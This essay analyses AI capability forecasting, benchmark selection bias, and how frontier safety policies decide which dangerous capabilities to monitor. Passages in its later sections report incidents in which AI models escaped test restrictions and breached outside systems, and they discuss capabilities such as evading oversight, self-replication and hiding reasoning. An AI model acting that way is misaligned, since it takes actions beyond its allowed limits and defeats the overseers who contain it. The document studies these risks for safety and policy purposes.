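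The institute has also tried votes, asking its expert panel in one question to predict what share of a vote each of several scenarios would win as the best match to reality. A commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that such shares aren't probabilities, just as a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its report. Judges and votes can settle vague questions, but the answers are harder to interpret than a test score.

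Making a vague question precise can also change what it is about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, points out that a forecasting platform has to replace "reaching AGI" with concrete criteria. These are narrower than the general idea and easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably too early for AGI in the broad sense. In early 2026 the median on Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts, was about 2033. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The forecasters and the years also differed, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of narrowing. But wording alone can move the median by decades. When the same survey asked about the full automation of labour, the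 median was 2116.

Even a question tied to a benchmark can become impossible to settle. Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon, which soon looked too low. She had noted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR would need new tasks to measure even that accurately, and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be too long for METR to measure precisely. A follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that METR's suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once by early March. Very fast progress is therefore the hardest to score. If organisers discard questions that their tests can no longer settle, forecasters will look less cautious than they were.

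People also prefer questions they can settle soon. Traders on prediction markets don't want to tie up money for decades, and Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters get feedback. Questions over such a short period are interesting when the answer might change, which favours tests on which scores are rising quickly. The recommendation is sensible, but the better forecasting record it produced would still cover the same sort of capability.

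### The evidence available to forecasters

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts up to August 12, 2026. It covers 62 AI systems and 71 substantive quantitative events, nearly all of them benchmark results. METR supplied 52 of the 71 events (73.2%). Sixteen sources appear in the record, but by a standard index it is more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half.

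The 73% figure probably overstates METR's dominance. Costa lists both a 50% and an 80% time horizon for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 METR events. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 26 of 45, or 58%. Either way, METR's choice of tasks affects most of the record, and Costa notes that no other long-running programme overlaps with METR's, so the bias specific to it can't be estimated.

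Costa originally planned to forecast capabilities from the computing power used to train each system. Of the 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of computing power and 26 had a METR time horizon, but only seven had both, which the forecast required. METR had measured none of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download, while most of the closed systems lacked a compute estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who wants to relate computing power to time horizons therefore has to rely on a few older systems. Costa chose many of the systems for this particular analysis and calls the record "an audit sample, not a census", so these proportions don't describe AI evidence in general.

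The audit also shows how much a trend can depend on the test. For the seven systems with horizons on both METR's old task suite and its new one, each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If the 1.2 estimate is right, a seven-month doubling time on the old suite would be just under six months on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two records without converting them would see progress appear to speed up when METR changed its tasks.

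### What the tournaments and surveys covered

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and by September 2025 the institute could score 38 of them. Some of the AI questions were about inputs such as spending on the largest training run, as *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes, but the widely reported surprises came from questions about tests with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

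| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but experts had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000. Across all the scored questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

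AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen in AI in 2025. About half of the survey covered five benchmarks related to AI research. Most respondents read AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
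|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts look good, but about two-thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard made theirs after OpenAI announced its o3 system, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. o3 raised the top FrontierMath score to 24% and the top SWE-Bench score to 71.7%, which gave these later forecasters an advantage. Settling the questions also took some judgment. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and other systems might have done better. Halfway through the year, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts*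 (2025) gave an approximate top score read off a graph.

Forecasters did worse on questions without a benchmark. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by December, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its systems. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks during the year, so nobody could settle that question. The 2026 survey again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and also asks how much AI speeds up research.

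The institute's panel asks about much more than benchmarks. Its first three rounds covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The median expert expects AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of a "technology of the century". It will take many years to find out how accurate such forecasts are.

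### Too cautious, or asked about the wrong things?

Forecasters may have underestimated benchmark scores because they are too cautious about AI in general. If so, their forecasts for nursing or management are probably too cautious as well. Alternatively, question writers may mostly choose tests that AI is about to solve, in which case the errors are weak evidence about other domains.

The choice of questions could produce the errors even if forecasters aren't cautious in general. Suppose AI has a success rate of 27% in each of ten domains. Over the next year, it gains two log-odds in five of them, reaching 73%, and nothing in the others. Forecasters can't tell which five will improve, so they predict the average gain of one log-odds in every domain, which gives a forecast of 50%. If question writers ask only about the five domains that improve, every forecast is too low and the forecasters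 look badly biased. Raising all their forecasts to 73% would make them overestimate progress in the other five even more.

This explanation requires forecasters to treat a fast-moving test like an average one, even though they can see its name and past scores. Some seem to have done so on Cybench, where several of those who explained their forecasts said only that the benchmark was hard and didn't extend its trend. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test, which is a mistake about publicity rather than AI. But on SWE-Bench Verified, some forecasters explicitly reasoned that developers optimise for the test and that scores climb quickly in the middle of the scale, and the median forecast was too high.

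The older data provides the strongest evidence that forecasters were generally cautious about AI. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the result on the MATH benchmark was at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated climate technology, so they seem to have been cautious only about AI, not about technology in general.

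The 2025 survey gives much less support to either explanation, because the benchmark forecasts were too low on two tests, too high on one and nearly right on two. But these forecasters were unusually bullish, so their results can't show whether a typical expert has stopped being cautious. Their revenue forecast was far too low, and an outdated baseline explains only part of the error, since tripling the correct baseline of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue depends on prices and customers as well as capability, so this error is weak evidence about how forecasters judge unmeasured skills.

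Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come closer to a useful test, because they include tasks that mostly have no benchmark. For each of five areas, Cotra picked one task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores them as of August 13:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
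| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |
| Playing games | Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2 as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
| Designing games | Simple visual novel: probably done | Ten-hour text adventure of high quality: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story: close | Festival-quality short film: not done |
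| Logistics | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding with 100 guests: far from done |

Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than forecast, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. The stated probabilities imply five successes in ten tasks by December, or about three by mid-August if they arrive evenly. AI had two clear successes, one probable and one ambiguous by then, so the count alone shows a smaller error. The largest surprise was in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check. This fits the view that errors on benchmarks don't carry over fully, but ten tasks scored by the person who made the forecasts can't establish it. Cotra also chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems", so even this set leans toward what AI does well.

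In a better comparison, organisers would ask the same forecasters about benchmarks and other domains on the same day. They would draw the other domains at random from a broad list, whether or not tests for them existed. They would build any missing tests afterwards and have judges score old and new systems blind. For each question, they would record where the result fell relative to the forecasters' range.

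If forecasters are too cautious about AI in general, most results should be above their median forecasts on both the benchmarks and the random domains. If the choice of questions explains the errors, most benchmark results should be above the median, but results in the random domains should fall on both sides of it. The organisers would have to set the questions in advance and report any they couldn't settle. They would also have to repeat the exercise for several years, since one unexpectedly good AI system can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once.

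Without such a comparison, past errors justify putting some extra weight on fast progress when a cautious group forecasts a benchmark, but not when it forecasts progress on work that nobody has measured.

### Which forecasting methods survive

Researchers also select among forecasting methods. A straight trend line is easy to publish and repeat, while an analyst who finds no usable trend often has no result to present. Costa's audit, a rare exception, began as a forecast and became a paper about why the data could not support one. Nobody knows how many other attempts researchers have abandoned.

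Abandoned attempts matter because a short record can form a straight line by luck. Suppose the chance of this is 10% and 20 analysts each try a different measure. The chance that at least one finds a clean but meaningless trend is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Readers who see only that trend can't tell how many other attempts failed. They can protect themselves by judging a method on data that arrived after it was published, and Costa recommends that forecasters set such a test in advance. Simple extrapolation did reasonably well by this standard in the 2022 tournament.

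Agreement among the surviving methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift toward earlier dates in surveys, markets and computing-based models as a stronger signal on the grounds that the methods are independent. But they also write in their review that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, that the field relies on a few models, and that nobody has systematically replicated the most influential ones. Survey respondents and market traders can also read the models and look at METR's graph, so the methods may agree partly because they use the same evidence.

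The AI Futures Project's timeline model shows how much a forecast can depend on one measure. The original version relied on METR's time horizon, while the current one uses a weighted mixture of forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time-horizon method has a weight of 20% and gives a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by 2029. If a new set of tasks cut that chance to 30%, the overall chance would fall by 6 percentage points, compared with 30 in a model based only on time horizons.

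Lifland and colleagues now give uplift the most weight. One reason is that they can say more clearly what level of uplift corresponds to the Automated Coder. Another is that uplift's growth looks closer to exponential than that of time horizons, relative to computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The first reason is good because it ties the measure to the event they want to forecast. The second is more open to selection effects, since a measure can follow a clean curve for a while by chance.

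The drawback they accept is that uplift is harder to measure than time horizons. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

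## Which dangerous capabilities are monitored

AI companies also have to choose between measures that are easy to collect and measures close to what they fear. For dangerous capabilities, this choice has direct consequences, because a company tests new models for the capabilities it monitors and plans safeguards for the point at which they become dangerous. It may do neither for a capability it leaves off its list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve developers that have published such policies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, also contains a list.

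### Four lists

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the EU Code. It takes the EU Code's categories from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025).

| Capability or risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
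| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Yes, since 2025 | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Research only | Threshold | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI measures its tracked capabilities whenever it releases a covered model. For its research categories, it works on tests and threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. Google DeepMind's column combines two versions of its framework. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* gives the list from September 2025, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version merged misalignment with machine learning research.

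Only two rows have a tracked category or threshold in every column. The most surprising gap is cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy sets no threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra's cybersecurity capability made it the first model that OpenAI placed at its highest danger level, "Critical". Anthropic says its policy isn't meant to be comprehensive and that it handles other concerns elsewhere, so the gap doesn't mean the company ignores cyberattacks. But a forecaster who treated Anthropic's thresholds as a full list of dangerous capabilities would have missed the first one to reach OpenAI's top level.

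### How a capability gets on or off a list

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. It tracks a capability if the risk meets five conditions:

1. Someone can identify a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. The threat model really does lead to harm on that scale.
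4. The harm is new, in that people couldn't bring it about at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Being measurable is therefore a formal condition. This makes sense for a list that triggers safeguards, because a threshold can't work if nobody can measure it. For a forecaster, the same condition excludes capabilities for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are or how soon they will arrive. Nuclear weapons are an example. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, explains that nobody can fully study this risk outside a classified setting. It also gives a reason to worry less, which is that a weapon requires materials that are very hard to get.

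In April 2025, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. It had been part of a broader category, model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because rapid acceleration of AI research would be a distinct, new and possibly irreversible risk, and because the company measured it with different tests. The rest of model autonomy, including an AI's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, became a subject for research because OpenAI considered those threat models too immature to track.

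The same update removed persuasion. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI was no longer treating persuasion as a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He agrees that the concerns OpenAI has in mind are mundane and reversible, but doubts that the threat will stay that way.

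The stated reason for this removal is severity, but difficulty of measurement may also have played some part. OpenAI's document for regulators has to cover manipulation because the EU Code does, and it uses a much lower bar for harm (more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident). The document sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company thinks monitoring a model for manipulation after release would work better than testing it beforehand.

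Anthropic publishes no such checklist. The company has to explain in its regular risk reports how it decided which threats to assess, and its board approves changes to the policy. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now the company evaluates only AI research, because AI systems are probably already good at it and because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. Both of these stated reasons could skew the tracked set toward domains where progress is fast. Anthropic's third reason is that faster AI research could make all the other threats arrive sooner, which would justify the choice even if the other fields were easy to test.

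Anthropic made a similar swap in October 2024, six months before OpenAI. It added a threshold for AI research and downgraded autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It had originally included replication partly to have a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later decided the level it had chosen was too low to justify the extra safeguards.

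The two companies' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they read each other's policies. OpenAI writes that its update drew on other companies' frameworks, and that one from Meta helped shape the five conditions. Companies that draw on the same sources are more likely to omit the same capabilities, though they don't always follow one another. AI News' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains* reports that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind was concerned about models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

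Google DeepMind's first list of dangerous capabilities, from 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In *Frontier Safety*, the company says it will keep developing the framework as it identifies new risks. It also commits to detecting when a model reaches each dangerous level, so it needs some kind of test for every capability it lists.

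The EU Code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It adds a non-exhaustive list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as making up facts), and requires developers to look for further risks themselves. Some of the listed capabilities, such as evading human oversight, are very hard to test. Regulators can therefore list a capability before anyone knows how to measure it, as they did with manipulation, which shows forecasters where trend data is missing.

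### What the common benchmarks cover

Prandi and colleagues measured how well widely used benchmarks match the EU's list. They reviewed the documentation of five leading developers, selected five of the 23 benchmarks they found there, and added Humanity's Last Exam. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with every capability and propensity it tests. To check the labels, human experts classified 597 of the questions. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

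Most questions tested a propensity. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to make up facts and 31.2% tested for unreliable performance. These shares can overlap because one question can have several labels. No questions tested three of the capabilities (evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research) or two of the propensities (colluding with other AI systems and coming into conflict with them).

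Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four systemic risks. The last column below covers only the questions that test the dangerous ability itself.

| Risk | Reported coverage | Questions on the ability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN threats | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on the three empty capabilities |

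The manipulation category looks well covered only because it includes made-up facts and social bias. Most of the questions on made-up facts come from MMLU, where a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a sign that the model makes up facts. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, test manipulation, persuasion or deception. Nearly all the coverage of loss of control comes from 813 questions on misalignment, which mostly test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

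Even the 1.7% for CBRN threats is probably too high. More than half of it comes from questions in Humanity's Last Exam that the AI judge labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, but the exam barred questions related to weapons of mass destruction. The judge gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions, and gave the labels for made-up facts and unreliability to almost exactly as many. The most likely explanation is that it attached a standard set of labels to hard questions. The human check could easily have missed this because it included only 30 questions from the exam.

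The study is good evidence that a high score on a popular general benchmark reveals little about the dangers on the EU's list, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for them. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks and SecureBio, a test that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Specialised benchmarks also exist for cybersecurity (Cybench) and AI research (RE-Bench). The number of questions is also a poor measure of coverage, because twenty realistic tasks can reveal more about a dangerous ability than thousands of exam questions. Developers can run private tests for the missing capabilities, but outside forecasters can't use those results to fit trends if they can't see them.

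### Automated AI research

Automated AI research has more benchmarks than most dangerous capabilities, but those benchmarks miss much of the risk. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Current benchmarks mainly test the software engineering involved and provide little evidence about how well AI can generate ideas or decide which ones to pursue. It is also unclear how much a higher score raises the productivity of a company's researchers, because fitting AI into real projects takes effort.

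Even a perfect benchmark of research skill would not measure the consequences of automating research, such as whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. If they are right, easily scored work would have an advantage in research as it does in training, and companies would make models more capable faster than they learned to control them.

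Another is whether people can still supervise the work. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, for example by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by giving reviewers better tools. A benchmark score can't show which is happening. They therefore propose 14 measures, including these:

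| Question | Measures that are easier to collect | Measures that take more work |
|---|---|---|
| How much research has AI taken over? | Number of researchers, use of computing power, share of spending that goes on capital | How researchers spend their time |
| Does safety research speed up as much as capabilities research? | Tests for each kind of research, staff surveys | Randomised comparisons of work by people and AI |
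| Can people still supervise the work? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions, lists of what AI systems may do, how researchers spend their time | Records of AI systems subverting controls, later reviews of how well oversight worked |

None of these measures is reliable by itself. For example, if a company spends $3 billion a year on computing and $1 billion on researchers, capital is 75% of the total. If the company triples its computing budget, that share rises to 90%, even if AI does none of the researchers' work. Records of how researchers spend their time would help show whether a rising share reflects automation or just more spending on computing. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together.

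Companies hold most of the data, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest having governments collect part of it in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and having outside researchers estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources. Forecasters would get useful evidence about whether automation is happening, but industry totals could hide one company that is far ahead of the others.

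Anthropic has found automated AI research hard to define and measure, even with full access to its own data. It will consider its threshold met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if research by AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement by some measure, doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold one. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that an earlier version of the threshold had been met, and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, however much of the research it does.

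### Why a slow capability can arrive first

Monitoring is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. If each capability improves steadily and is dangerous without help from the others, then

time to first crossing = minimum over domains of (threshold − level) ÷ rate.

Suppose a tracked domain is four doublings short of the threshold at which it becomes dangerous, and improves by two doublings a year. It will cross the threshold in two years. An untracked domain that is only one doubling short and improves by 0.6 doublings a year will cross in about 1.7 years, four months earlier, even though it improves less than a third as fast. It would cross second only if it improved by less than half a doubling a year.

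The fastest-improving domains are therefore not necessarily the most urgent. Speed matters more while AI is far from the threshold in every domain, but the remaining distance matters more as AI approaches several thresholds at once. Forecasters can't know that distance in a domain where nobody has measured AI's current capability.

Dates are also less certain in slow domains. If forecasters have misjudged the distance to a threshold by half a doubling, the date moves by three months in the fast domain and by ten months in the slow one. The error may come from where they place the threshold as well as from their estimate of the current level. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are watching for much the same event in AI research but define it differently. One of the indicators for OpenAI's Critical threshold is that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024,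 while Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double. If the speed-up doubled every year, Anthropic's condition would be met about 16 months before OpenAI's.

Many threats require several capabilities together. OpenAI, for instance, is particularly concerned about cyber capability combined with the ability to act for long periods without direction. Such a threat arrives only when the last necessary capability does. If one capability is a year away and another is three years away, a forecaster who tracks only the first will expect the threat two years too early. Leaving a capability off the list can thus make a forecast too early if that capability is what holds back a larger threat, or too late if it is dangerous by itself.

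### Known threats and unknown ones

It makes sense to concentrate monitoring on a few capabilities, chosen for how severe and plausible their harms are. Each capability needs a threat model, tests that bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards. Anthropic originally ran its full set of tests every three months, but found that this schedule led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so in 2024 it changed the interval to six months. Doubling the number of monitored capabilities without adding staff would probably also make testing less thorough.

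Concentrating on known threats has also produced a useful warning. In August 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused some of its work before it had established that the model did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. People at OpenAI had imagined this danger and set a threshold for it years earlier, and that threshold influenced the decision to pause.

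That success can't show how many dangers the list leaves out. OpenAI tracks a capability only after someone has identified a path from it to severe harm, so its list can't contain a threat that nobody has thought of. The first version of the framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a separate category. thezvi objects that the company now plans to revise the framework once such threats become known, which defeats the purpose of the category. The objection is fair, although a category without a threat model gives evaluators little idea of what to test.

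Incidents can reveal a threat that nobody listed, but only after something has gone wrong. Another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios describes this as one of several incidents in which models escaped the restrictions on their tests. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These incidents involved cyber capability, which OpenAI tracked. They apparently also involved long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, which OpenAI had classed as subjects for research. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

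Developers can therefore justify focusing mostly on a few severe and plausible threats, but not ignoring the rest. Monitoring AI research gives some indirect protection, since faster research would probably speed up unlisted capabilities too. But it would give no warning if an unlisted capability were already close to its threshold, because it could cross that threshold at the ordinary pace of progress.

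## How to build a sampling frame for dangerous capabilities

Companies monitor dangers that someone has already imagined, and they favour those that someone can measure. With a sampling frame, researchers work in the opposite order. They first list the capability domains in which AI could contribute to serious harm, whether or not tests exist, and then use a fixed rule to decide which ones to test. The design has seven steps:

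1. Fix the estimand.
2. List the population of domains.
3. Divide the list into strata, which are groups that researchers will sample at different rates.
4. Give every domain an inclusion probability above zero, before anyone sees results.
5. Draw the sample and measure AI's progress in each domain drawn.
6. Weight the results to correct for the unequal probabilities.
7. Keep testing the same panel of domains, whether or not AI improves at them.

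Benchmark builders rarely work this way, even on a small scale. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew any of their questions at random.

### Deciding what to estimate

The question "How fast are dangerous capabilities improving?" has no definite answer until we specify which domains to include and how much each one counts. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data, similarly define the time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so the same AI system can have a different horizon on a different set of tasks.

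A sampling frame for dangerous capabilities can be used to estimate two useful things. The first is the average yearly rate of improvement across all the listed domains, which would show how far the tracked domains are from typical. The second is the set of domains in which AI will soon cross a dangerous threshold, which a company or government would act on. A sampling design that works well for the first estimate can work poorly for the second.

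Researchers also have to specify what they are testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because the model alone may perform very differently. The number of attempts matters too. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI points out that tests before release can't show the limit of what a system can do if it improves with practice afterwards. Epoch had AI play a long strategy board game repeatedly to look for such improvement, and has found little sign of it so far.

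Finally, the estimand has to specify who is using the AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure how AI changes a credible path to harm. It compares that path to a ladder. Every actor already has some of the rungs, AI supplies a few more, and the rungs still missing separate the actor from the harm. The same system might supply every rung an expert lacks but only some of those a novice lacks, so the two would cross a threshold in different years.

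### Where a list could come from

Sherry and Thompson took a ready-made list of algorithms from textbooks. There is no equivalent for dangerous capabilities, but researchers could start from several existing lists.

| Candidate list | How an item gets on it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks | Someone is paid to do it | Crimes, and anything people can't do |
| Human abilities | Psychologists study it | Abilities that only AI has, and what a system tends to do |
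| Steps in threat pathways | An expert has worked out a route to harm | Routes nobody has thought of |
| Incident records | Something went wrong and someone reported it | Slow or hidden harm, and harm that hasn't happened yet |
| Usage logs | Customers already ask AI to do it | Tasks that AI can't do yet or refuses to do |

The longest of these is the O*NET list of nearly 19,000 occupational tasks. It covers much of the ordinary work that a dangerous project would need, such as laboratory work and programming. But it has no entry for copying oneself to another computer or evading one's own overseers, because no human occupation includes these tasks. Starting from a full list also doesn't guarantee complete results, since Mertens and colleagues have so far analysed only part of theirs.

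Lists of human abilities are much shorter. The OECD has developed nine indicators of AI capability based on human psychology. Each has five levels, and current systems are at level 2 or 3. The scales stop at full human equivalence, so they can't measure abilities beyond that. The levels are also so broad that a system could improve for years without moving up one. The indicators would therefore be more useful for checking a list's coverage than for measuring the rate of progress. The OECD (2026) has also mapped them to occupations, which would help researchers combine the two kinds of list.

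Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide human thinking into ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning. They found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). Revealing such gaps is one of the main uses of a list not based on existing benchmarks. At least two of these gaps could matter for safety, since social cognition would help a system manipulate people and metacognition would help it hide its reasoning. However, the researchers expect AI to have some cognitive processes that people lack, and they leave a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, for separate study.

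Threat pathways are closer to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies biological safety tests by method and by the area of biology they cover, and researchers could use its categories as strata. But a list of threat pathways has the same weakness as the companies' own lists, because an expert has to think of a pathway before anyone can list its steps.

Incident records can include harms that no expert predicted, but only after they have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI's part in it, a record has to survive, and the record has to reach someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If a dramatic kind of harm had a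 90% chance of passing each filter, 53% of cases would reach the database. If a less dramatic kind had a 50% chance at each filter, 1.6% would. The database would contain 34 times as many cases of the dramatic harm even if both were equally common.

Mengesha and colleagues sort harms into high, moderate and low inclusion probabilities, but nobody knows the exact probabilities, so nobody can correct for them. Slow harms are among the least likely to be included. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependency rarely produce a single event that someone could report. Incident records may therefore not make up for OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its list.

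Usage logs are large but concentrated on a few popular tasks. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used AI to match millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to occupational tasks. The 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use in that dataset, according to *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025). Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) puts computing and mathematical work at roughly 30% of Claude usage, compared with 4% of US jobs. A random sample of conversations would therefore mostly test popular tasks again. To reach rare tasks, researchers would have to sample from the list of task types instead.

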